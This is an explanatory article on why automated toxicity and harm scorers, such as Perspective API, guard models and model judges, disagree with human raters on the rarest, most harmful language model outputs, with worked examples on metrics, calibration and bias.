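# Disagreement between automated harm scorers and human raters on the worst outputs of language models

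## How outputs are scored for harm, and why the worst ones are hard to check

A harm scorer is a model that gives a text a number for how toxic or harmful it is. Developers of language models use scorers to filter training data, to block bad responses before anyone reads them, and to calculate the harm rates they publish for new models. Researchers test scorers against human opinion, which remains the standard. They ask people to rate a sample of texts, run the scorer on the same sample, and measure how closely the scores agree with the ratings.

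Automated scorers and human raters often agree well on ordinary text. But most of what a current language model writes is harmless, so a scorer can do well on a random sample of its outputs while getting the few dangerous ones wrong. These are tail events, which are rare outputs at the harmful extreme of the distribution of human ratings.

### Why scorers replace people

The most obvious reason is that human ratings are expensive at scale. In *Who's asking?* (2024), a study of how the user's persona changes what a chatbot will answer, raters earned 25 dollars an hour and needed an estimated 30 seconds per rating, or about 21 cents each. That is affordable for the study's 3,922 ratings, but ten ratings on each of a million outputs would cost about two million dollars at the same rate.

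The worst outputs are also hard to check because they are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's moderation system was built, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, someone sampling at random would have to read about 250,000 prompts to collect 100 cases, which would cost more than $50,000 with one rater per prompt. These rates are for prompts, but safety training makes bad model outputs rare too. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats policy-violating responses as rare for that reason.

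People also take half a minute per text, which is fine for research but too slow for a live chatbot. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports 0.37 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a scorer that monitors 64 responses at once on one data-centre chip. At that rate, checking a 500-token answer takes about a fifth of a second, and the operator can stop the answer partway through.

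Reading the worst outputs may also harm the people who check them. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one international company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% of them. The survey cannot show that the job caused the distress, though moderators who saw distressing material every day scored worse than those who saw it less often. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that people who provoke language models into harmful outputs and document the results face similar risks, plus some that come from having to play the malicious user. According to Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, the psychological harm to moderators and the growing volume of content have both pushed moderation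 towards automation, but human moderators are still needed because cultures differ on what is acceptable.

### Toxicity classifiers, guard models and model judges

Toxicity classifiers are the oldest kind of scorer still in wide use. Developers train a modest-sized language model on comments that people have rated, until it can predict the ratings of new comments. The best known is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and separate scores for threats, insults and other attributes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a response time of 100 milliseconds and a peak load of 500 million requests a day. Of the 241 papers it surveys, 61 used Perspective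 API to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Jigsaw will shut down the service on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Detoxify is the main open alternative, a set of three classifiers that anyone can download. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary in 2020, using data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. The "original" model was trained on Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" one on the Civil Comments data described below, and a multilingual one covers seven languages. The model card, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, lists a score of 0.986 for the original model on the competition's test, against 0.989 for the winning entry. The unbiased model's score of 0.936 isn't comparable, because it comes from a different test that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on comments about particular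 identity groups. Unitary also warns that a comment with swearing will probably be scored as toxic whatever the author meant, even if the author was mocking themselves.

Guard models, which came with chatbots, are language models tuned to classify prompts, responses or both as safe or unsafe. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes the pattern set by Meta's Llama Guard, in which the operator lists hazards in the guard's instructions and the guard returns a verdict with the categories that the text violates. Operators who want a number instead can use the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe". Guards range from HaloGuard's 0.8 billion parameters to the 120 billion of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the guards compared in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), although the distillation paper puts current guards at 1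 to 9 billion. Guards also differ in what they look for, so two can disagree about a response even when both work as intended. WildGuard's training data has 13 risk categories, and *ExpGuard* (2026) describes another guard with 14.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's response for harm. It needs no special training. The researcher writes a scoring guide, pastes in the response and asks for a grade. A guard model used to grade responses is also a judge. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), the judges grade severity from 1 to 5, and a cut-off then converts the grade to safe or unsafe. Judges are the most flexible scorers and probably the least consistent across kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at explicit harm such as violence, and generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields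 such as finance.

### What a human rating is

Much of the work on toxicity uses one collection of comments. Civil Comments, a platform that hosted online comments, closed in 2017 and made its archive of about 1.8 million comments public. Jigsaw then paid crowd workers to rate each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that 8,899 workers took part and that a comment's score is the share of its raters who called it toxic, so four out of five gives 0.8. By convention, a comment counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the paper in which Jigsaw introduced the data, reports that 8% of the comments meet this threshold.

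The number of raters varies. The usual plan was ten raters per comment, but *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) notes that more than 100 people saw some comments. The sample entry on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, had four. If half of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, the share in a panel of ten will typically differ from that by about 0.16, so the human rating is itself a noisy measurement.

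Strictly, the score also measures consensus. A comment gets a 1.0 whether ten people all find it a bit rude or all find it vile. The dataset has a separate column for severe toxicity, but the main score, which most studies use, doesn't distinguish the worst comments from the most obviously rude ones.

### Measures of agreement, and what each one misses

Suppose people would call 80 of 1,000 outputs harmful, the same share as in Civil Comments. A scorer flags 100 outputs, including 60 of those 80. The usual counts are then as follows.

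| Term | Meaning | In the example | What it misses about rare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score at or above which an output counts as harmful | Wherever the operator put it to get 100 flags | How far beyond the cut-off an output lies |
| Prevalence | Share of outputs that people would call harmful | 80 of 1,000, or 8% | Severity: an insult and a death threat count the same |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that people also call harmful | 60 of 100, or 60% | Every harmful output that got no flag; it also drops as harm gets rarer, even if the scorer stays the same |
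| Sensitivity | Share of harmful outputs that the scorer flags | 60 of 80, or 75% | Which 20 got through, since they may be the worst 20 |
| Specificity | Share of harmless outputs that the scorer passes | 880 of 920, or 96% | The harmful outputs altogether |

Plain accuracy is the least useful measure. The scorer in the example matches people on 94% of outputs, but one that never flags anything would match them on 92%. Markov and colleagues met this problem when they audited their human labellers. On random samples, the labellers' accuracy could look arbitrarily high because nearly every text was harmless. So for each category, the auditors drew ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and judged the labellers on those. *AILuminate*'s developers design their scorers around the false-safe rate, the share of violating responses that a scorer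 passes as safe (one minus sensitivity).

A small random sample may contain no seriously harmful outputs. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with text and images, compared its model judge with human raters on 50 randomly chosen outputs. If one output in a hundred is gravely harmful, a sample of that size will include none of them about 60% of the time. The check also compared average scores, which can match even when the individual scores differ. On one set of responses, the judge's average was 2.77 and the human average was 2.81.

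**AUROC** does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a scorer ranks a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Borkan and colleagues favour it partly because it does not shift with the ratio of harmful to harmless texts. But it averages over all pairs, so misranking a small group of texts barely changes it. In Borkan and colleagues' results, an early Perspective model had an AUROC of 0.98 for separating toxic from harmless sentences in a set of simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual". The figure fell to 0.43, worse than chance, when they compared the harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set.

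A score is **calibrated** if it equals the observed frequency of harm, so that people judge 70% of the texts scored 0.7 to be harmful. Perspective's score is not calibrated on ordinary text because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised it to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A scorer can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing toxic comments from others, as when it gives every Civil Comments text 0.08. Where high scores are rare, calibration at the top of the scale can be checked on only a handful of texts.

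**Cohen's kappa** corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own rate of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. For the scorer above, chance agreement is 83.6% and kappa is 0.63. The scorer that never flags anything has a kappa of zero.

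*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two model judges from different companies gave the same verdict on 95.2% of 250 responses, yet their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. These figures imply that the judges disagreed on 12 responses and each called about 20 unsafe, so they agreed on only about 14 of the roughly 26 responses that at least one of them called unsafe. Kappa reflects this only indirectly. It also treats every disagreement as equally serious and changes with the share of unsafe responses in the sample. The paper's human check reached 0.86 on a sample with extra unsafe responses added on purpose, so that figure is not comparable with the 0.67.

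**Krippendorff's alpha** is a similar measure for any number of raters, even if some of them didn't rate every output. It is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Who's asking?* alpha was 0.378 after an automated rater joined the human ones, close to its value for the human raters alone, and the paper concludes that the automated rater is a reasonable proxy. That seems generous, because adding one rater to a large group cannot change a pooled average much, and the change is even smaller if that rater's mistakes fall on a few rare outputs.

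**Spearman correlation** compares two rankings of the outputs, one by human rating and one by automated score. If d is the difference between an output's two ranks, and there are n outputs with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Researchers like it because it ignores the scale of the scores, but it gives every output equal weight, and nearly all outputs are mild.

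### A correlation of 0.94 that misses the ten worst outputs

Suppose a scorer orders the 990 milder outputs in a set of 1,000 exactly as people do, but ranks the ten worst as the safest. The 990 milder outputs each move up ten places, adding 990 × 10² = 99,000 to the sum of squared rank differences. The ten worst each drop 990 places, adding 10 × 990² = 9,801,000. The sum is 9,900,000, and Spearman's formula gives a correlation of 1 − 59,400,000 / 999,999,000, or 0.94.

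Most people would call this scorer excellent, but it gives the ten worst outputs its lowest scores. An operator who rejects the 100 highest-scoring outputs releases all ten, and one who rejects the 990 highest-scoring outputs releases only those ten. AUROC is little better at revealing this failure. It is still 0.875 if people call the worst 80 outputs harmful, and it drops to zero only if "harmful" means the ten worst.

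The failure shows up among the outputs that people rate worst. The correlation is 0.46 for the worst 100 and −0.50 for the worst 20. But calculating these figures requires human ratings of the worst outputs, which random sampling seldom finds.

A scorer's overall correlation with human ratings, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how well it scores the most harmful outputs, known as the tail. A scorer with a low correlation might misrank the harmless outputs and get every dangerous one right. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use Spearman correlation to describe how far their test scorers diverge from the ratings they treat as human, with values from 0.57 to 0.78. Those values cover the whole range of responses. For the harm they want to limit, they use measures of the tail.

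### VaR and CVaR

Two of these measures come from finance, where a bank cares less about its average day than about its worst ones. Here are ten human ratings in order:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9

The mean is 0.22, which seems mild. Value at risk (VaR) is a chosen upper quantile. At the 80% level, it is the lowest rating with at least 80% of the list at or below it, here 0.3. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the ratings above that point. The worst 20% of the list are 0.6 and 0.9, so CVaR is 0.75.

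If the two worst outputs instead scored 1.0, the maximum, the mean would rise slightly to 0.27 and CVaR would rise to 1.0. VaR would stay at 0.3, because it only marks where the tail begins. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR because quantiles such as VaR carry no information about more extreme values and so often understate the risk.

A drawback of CVaR is that it relies on few outputs. In a sample of 200 rated outputs, the CVaR of the worst 10% uses only 20 of them, and that of the worst 1% uses two. It also depends on the quality of the ratings. If people give 1.0 to everything from a crude insult to a credible threat, CVaR will not distinguish between them.

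### Where scorers and people part

Automated scorers respond to surface cues. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), model judges sometimes gave responses high marks just for containing safety-related words, while human experts marked down responses that left the warning until the end. Scorers are also applied to text unlike their training data. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own traffic, where the texts were much longer. Human raters often disagree about the correct labels, and in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) they disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Finally, the scales are arbitrary, so the same cut-off can mean different things in different settings. In *Toxic Bias* (2025), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that moderation based on Perspective's score would catch about four times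 as many tweets in German as in English translation.

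## Detoxified language models rated by Perspective API and by people

In 2021 a team at DeepMind used several methods to make a language model less toxic, then had both Perspective API and people rate its outputs. On average, both rated the outputs less toxic than before. But the stronger the detoxification, the less toxic people found the outputs that Perspective still scored as very toxic, until most of those high scores were false alarms.

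### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

The DeepMind team used *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that measures how often a language model produces toxic text when continuing ordinary web text. Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from pages linked on Reddit and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts scored 0.5 or higher, which counted as toxic. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

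**Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. **Probability of toxicity** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48, meaning that nearly half of these prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic.

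Both metrics depend on a model's worst outputs, which is sensible for a safety benchmark but makes them very sensitive to false alarms. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, independently of each other, a model that never writes anything harmful will have a probability of toxicity of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%.

Neither metric uses human ratings. Gehman and colleagues did check Perspective against their own judgement on 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents (correlation 0.83) and 80% of the outputs (correlation 0.65). The samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective was already less reliable on machine-written text before anyone tried to lower the scores.

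### Three ways to lower the score

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a collection of about 365 million web documents called C4. They tried three methods, alone and in combination:

- **Training-set filtering.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a cut-off and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
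- **Output filtering.** They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on Civil Comments to score each continuation. The generator got up to four attempts to produce one that scored below 0.01. If all four failed, it returned the lowest-scoring one.
- **Steering.** A method called PPLM ("plug and play language models") uses a toxicity classifier to push the model's internal state away from toxic text while it writes. Combined with GPT-2, this was the strongest earlier result on the benchmark.

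The probability of toxicity fell as follows.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with steering (earlier best) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| DeepMind's model, untreated | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and steering | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

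Welbl and colleagues describe the best results as a 6-fold improvement over the earlier best on toxic prompts and a 17-fold improvement on non-toxic ones. The 17-fold figure is imprecise because it relies on a score rounded to 0.01, so the actual improvement could be anywhere from about 11-fold to 35-fold. Still, two fairly simple filters had reduced the metric nearly to zero, and adding steering could barely lower it further.

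The team used BERT for the output filter so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and score them. This separated the two only partly, because the team had used Perspective to filter the training data, and BERT was trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw's own crowd workers. In their review of Perspective's use in research, Hartmann and colleagues similarly point out that when test labels come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective, agreement with those labels shows consistency with the scheme but doesn't establish that the scheme measures toxicity well.

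### What the human raters found

For the human study, the team generated longer continuations of up to 100 tokens, because 20 tokens often gave too little context for a judgement. They trimmed each continuation to its last full sentence, because a cut in mid-word could leave "ass" at the end of a harmless sentence and raise its toxicity score.

The researchers prepared 300 texts for each version of the model. A random sample would have contained very few high scores, so they took 35% of the texts from those scored below 0.25, 35% from 0.25 to 0.5, 15% from 0.5 to 0.75, and 15% from above 0.75. They also limited texts scored above 0.5 to 30% for the raters' sake. They weighted the ratings when averaging to undo the oversampling. For example, if 1% of a model's outputs score above 0.75 but these make up 15% of its sample, each should count for one-fifteenth of what it would in a plain average.

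At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. They saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity, using Jigsaw's labels. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, dropped the "not sure" answers (about 1%), and averaged the rest. Agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the untreated model and 0.48 over all models. Raters found the instructions ambiguous on sarcasm, neutral reports of violence, quotations of toxic text and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. Because the two toxic labels count the same, the human average doesn't reflect severity, and neither does the main Civil Comments score.

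The average human rating and the average Perspective score both fell as the treatment became stronger. This is evidence in the scorer's favour, since ranking these models by Perspective alone would have given roughly the same order as ranking them by human ratings.

For continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85 whatever the detoxification treatment, while the average human rating dropped to near zero. After strong detoxification, most of these continuations were false positives. Welbl and colleagues' examples include a tasting note for a Belgian-style ale, which Perspective scored at 0.90, and an advertisement for learning the double bass and bassoon in ten weeks, which it scored at 0.95.

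For the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods, the team had only three texts in the top band, so that data point is very weak evidence. The trend across the weaker treatments is better evidence. Over the whole sample, agreement between Perspective and the raters did not simply get worse with every added treatment. The Spearman correlation was 0.49 for the untreated model, 0.30 with the strictest training filter and 0.17 with both filters, but it returned to 0.49 when the team added steering. Steering alone gave 0.59.

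The human study was also too small to confirm rates as low as the automatic ones. The lowest band supplied about 105 of the 300 texts per setting but represents a much larger share of a detoxified model's output. Even if raters had called none of those 105 texts toxic, the true share of toxic texts in that band could have been as high as 3%.

### Identity terms among the false alarms

Some words were overrepresented among the flagged continuations, those that scored above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's flagged continuations, compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% for the untreated model to 11.7% with that filter.

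This does not necessarily mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. Suppose the untreated model produces 1,000 flagged texts, 41 of which contain the word "gay". If filtering keeps those 41 and removes nine in ten of the others, the share containing the word rises to 41 out of about 137, or 30%.

One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The 30.2% figure is therefore not a false-positive rate.

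The usual explanation is that toxic comments often attack groups by name, so the name becomes a statistical sign of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues note that a classifier often learns the simplest association that predicts its labels. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, people had labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups as hate speech. A classifier trained on data like that scores well by treating the word itself as evidence of hate speech.

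Their 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services found that identity terms still contributed to false positives in all of them. Perspective did better than the others on neutral sentences that merely named a group. These made up 6% of the false positives that the auditors classified for Perspective, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Newer general-purpose models can make the same mistake. In a test from Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

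### Prompts in African-American English

Dialect causes similar problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. The human labels were partly responsible, because raters who learned a tweet's likely dialect became less likely to call it offensive.

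Welbl and colleagues prompted language models with tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English, then scored the continuations with Perspective API. For the untreated model, the probability of toxicity was 0.72 with the African-American English prompts and 0.59 with the others. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it was 0.22 and 0.14. But human raters gave the untreated model's continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10, and the filtered model's 0.02 and 0.04. The raters saw no clear gap between the dialects, and Welbl and colleagues warn against relying on the automated scorer alone.

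The comparison is weaker than it looks. The human ratings cover only 100 texts per group, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so the data are consistent with a true gap of several percentage points in either direction for the untreated model. The scorer's gap is also smaller than 0.72 against 0.59 suggests, because those figures are the shares of prompts with at least one flagged continuation out of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations would be flagged. People could also have seen a gap of about 1.5 percentage points, which this study would probably have missed.

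The evidence is firmer that detoxification makes a model worse at handling African-American English. In DeepMind's results, filtering the training set harmed the model's ability to predict tweets in the dialect more than White-aligned ones. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. Steering multiplied the model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts a text less well, by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets that named minority groups. They blame the toxicity data, in which both the dialect and the identity terms are associated with the toxic label. So when a scorer wrongly flags harmless text, detoxification can make the model less able to write text like it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found a related weakness in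 reward models, the scorers that developers use to train chatbots towards human preferences. These were about 4% less accurate at matching those preferences on African-American texts.

### Why precision falls as harm becomes rare

Biased training data explains why certain harmless texts get high scores. It doesn't explain why false positives came to outnumber true ones after detoxification. For that, no new defect in the scorer is needed, because it follows from Bayes' rule:

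precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the scorer flags, or one minus specificity. A good scorer might flag 90% of the harmful outputs and only 2% of the harmless ones in a set of 100,000.

| Prevalence | Harmful outputs | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
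|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, but the amount of harmful text falls. After a developer makes a model a hundred times safer, 96% of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the scorer works as well as before.

A 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective API on a sample of Civil Comments in which half the comments were toxic. Perspective flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones, so 96% of the comments it flagged were toxic. At the same error rates, that share would fall to 68% if 8% of comments were toxic, as in the full dataset, and to 19% if 1% were. These figures are probably optimistic, because the auditors kept only comments whose label all the raters agreed on.

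The same arithmetic applies to the high scores that people rejected. Gehman and colleagues read Perspective's score as a probability of toxicity, but Jigsaw had normalised it to data in which half the comments were toxic. On such data, a score of 0.85 means odds of 17 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of texts are toxic, those odds must be divided by 99, which gives a probability of about 5%. This assumes that toxic and harmless texts each have the same spread of scores as in Jigsaw's data, which is doubtful for machine-written text. Even so, an average human rating near zero for texts that Perspective scores at 0.85 is roughly what one should expect from a scorer working as designed.

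Many benchmarks hide the problem because half their items are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors that predict unethical actions, instead reports precision at a prevalence of 8%. It counts monitors as informative if they miss at most 25% of unethical cases and have a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that misses 25% needs a false-positive rate below about 2.8% to reach that precision. If one case in a thousand were unethical, it would need a rate of about 0.03%, or one false alarm in roughly 3,000 harmless cases.

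Hu compared several models as moderators by a weighted total of their misses and false alarms. When 5% or less of the content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest total, with few false alarms but 54% of harmful content missed. That miss rate makes it a poor choice for catching rare, grave outputs, and it no longer has the lowest total once misses are weighted heavily enough relative to false alarms.

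*GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on a much larger language model, adapted DeepMind's procedure three months later and kept Perspective as the scorer. It warns that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be very problematic for an application. If one in a hundred outputs were toxic, about two in three flags from the scorer in the table would be wrong.

### What survives a filter

Detoxification can also change the scorer's error rates, which Bayes' rule takes as fixed. It removes texts according to a score, so the texts that get through are disproportionately those that the scorer misjudges.

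Suppose an operator runs the same scorer on 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and deletes everything it flags. That removes 900 harmful texts and 1,980 harmless ones. If the scorer is run again on the remaining 97,120, it flags nothing, so the measured rate of harm is zero. But 100 harmful texts remain, about one in 970, and the scorer misses all of them. Its sensitivity has dropped from 90% on the original outputs to 0% on the remaining ones.

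This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the damage is mild. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top results, so optimising further makes the true outcome worse. A harm scorer with such errors would occasionally give a very dangerous text one of the safest scores.

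The selection is harder to see because DeepMind used two scorers. The output filter returned a continuation only if BERT scored it below 0.01 or if it was the best of four attempts. So when Perspective gave a returned text a high score, BERT had usually given it a low one, and people mostly agreed with BERT. The correlations with human ratings are consistent with this. With the output filter alone, Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.35, while BERT's rose from 0.59 to 0.62. That doesn't prove BERT is the better scorer, because the researchers had picked texts by their Perspective scores, and a sample with more high Perspective scores will also contain more of Perspective's false alarms.

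The study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from lower prevalence and how much from selection, which require different corrections. If only prevalence has changed, the old error rates are enough to correct a reported rate of harm. If selection also contributed, those rates no longer apply, and somebody has to label a new sample of the outputs that remain after selection.

That sample should include texts with low scores. Harmful texts that a scorer misses are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones at the low end of the scale, so they are harder to find than the false alarms in DeepMind's study, which had the highest Perspective scores. Scorers may miss many texts that contain some kinds of harm. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of subtle hate speech, and flagged only 1.2% of the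 harmless ones. One ToxiGen item in Hu's test says that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slurs or swearing, and OLMo-2-7B rated it as safe.

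## Perspective API's changing score, 2017 to 2026

A scorer can rank texts fairly and still mislead people through its scale. Many users read Perspective's score as the probability that a text was toxic, but it was not that on ordinary text. They also picked different thresholds and compared scores from before and after Jigsaw retrained the model. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues shows how much research depends on that scale. Of the 241 papers, 50 used Perspective to measure toxicity in online discussions, 83 tested it on labelled datasets, usually as a baseline for other classifiers, and 18 criticised it. The rest used it to evaluate language models or filter their training data.

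### A definition that the labels did not follow

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled the training data were instructed that either was enough. A rater could therefore correctly label a crude joke between friends toxic even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away. The model learned from these labels, so its scores reflect the raters' looser rule.

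The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. In a 2025 field experiment that the review cites, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, and those people then spent less time on them. Some toxic content apparently keeps readers engaged, although it may still drive away the people it attacks.

Perspective also scored each text without its context. Google's 2020 interface specification includes an optional field for the article or comment a text responds to, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the scores as based on the text alone. They connect this to several known errors, such as flagging people who speak out against hate. For a language model, the missing context is usually the prompt. "Yes, two spoonfuls should be enough" is fine in reply to a question about sugar but dangerous in reply to one about poison. RealToxicityPrompts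 scores continuations without their prompts, whereas DeepMind's raters saw both, so missing context may explain some of the raters' disagreement with Perspective.

Talas and Hutchings, in *Hacker's Paradise*, tested Perspective on song lyrics from a cybercrime forum and found that it accepted long texts but scored only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention this limit. At about four characters per token, the limit is roughly 125 tokens, which is plenty for the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts but covers only the first quarter of a 500-token chatbot answer. A low score for a long answer is therefore no evidence that the text past the limit is harmless.

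### Different thresholds for the same score

RealToxicityPrompts counts a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Jigsaw said that most of its users set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. A comment tool for news sites rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default, according to Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*. Jigsaw published guidance on thresholds, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers had validated those thresholds only for particular tasks and datasets. Many papers didn't report which threshold they used.

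A newspaper and a safety benchmark can reasonably choose different thresholds, since they care differently about missed harm and false alarms. But comparing their results can mislead, as can drawing conclusions from a count that depends heavily on the threshold. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) examined tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election. Of the roughly 3,700 tweets that one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received, two scored above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.7, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 multiplied the apparent abuse by five.

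### Why a score of 0.9 can mean 8%

Welbl and colleagues call Perspective's scores calibrated probabilities, and Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. Both can be right, because a score is calibrated only for a particular mix of texts. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so they are calibrated for that mix but far too high for ordinary comments. Vidgen and colleagues understood the normalisation as mainly a way to keep 0.8 a useful threshold when Jigsaw updated the model. That requires scores to stay consistent, but not to match the real frequency of toxicity.

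Jigsaw's documentation made the score easy to misread. According to a passage that a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Google's interface specification instead describes the score as a level of confidence in the label. It also advises against using percentile scores, a different type, because their normalisation depends on a dataset that may not match the user's. The specification gives no such warning about the default probability score, which had the same weakness.

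The earlier conversion of a score of 0.85 into a probability of about 5% was one case of a general correction for a change in prevalence, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let s be the score, π₀ the prevalence in the data used for normalisation, and π the prevalence where someone applies the scorer. The odds that a text is toxic are the odds before seeing its score, π/(1 − π), multiplied by how many times more often that score occurs among toxic texts than among harmless ones. If the texts within each class are unchanged, that multiplier stays the same and only the starting odds change:

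corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

This is known as a prior-shift correction. Perspective's π₀ is 0.5, so the starting odds in the reference data are 1. Converting the odds back into a probability then gives:

corrected probability = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

For a score of 0.9 and a prevalence of 1%, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

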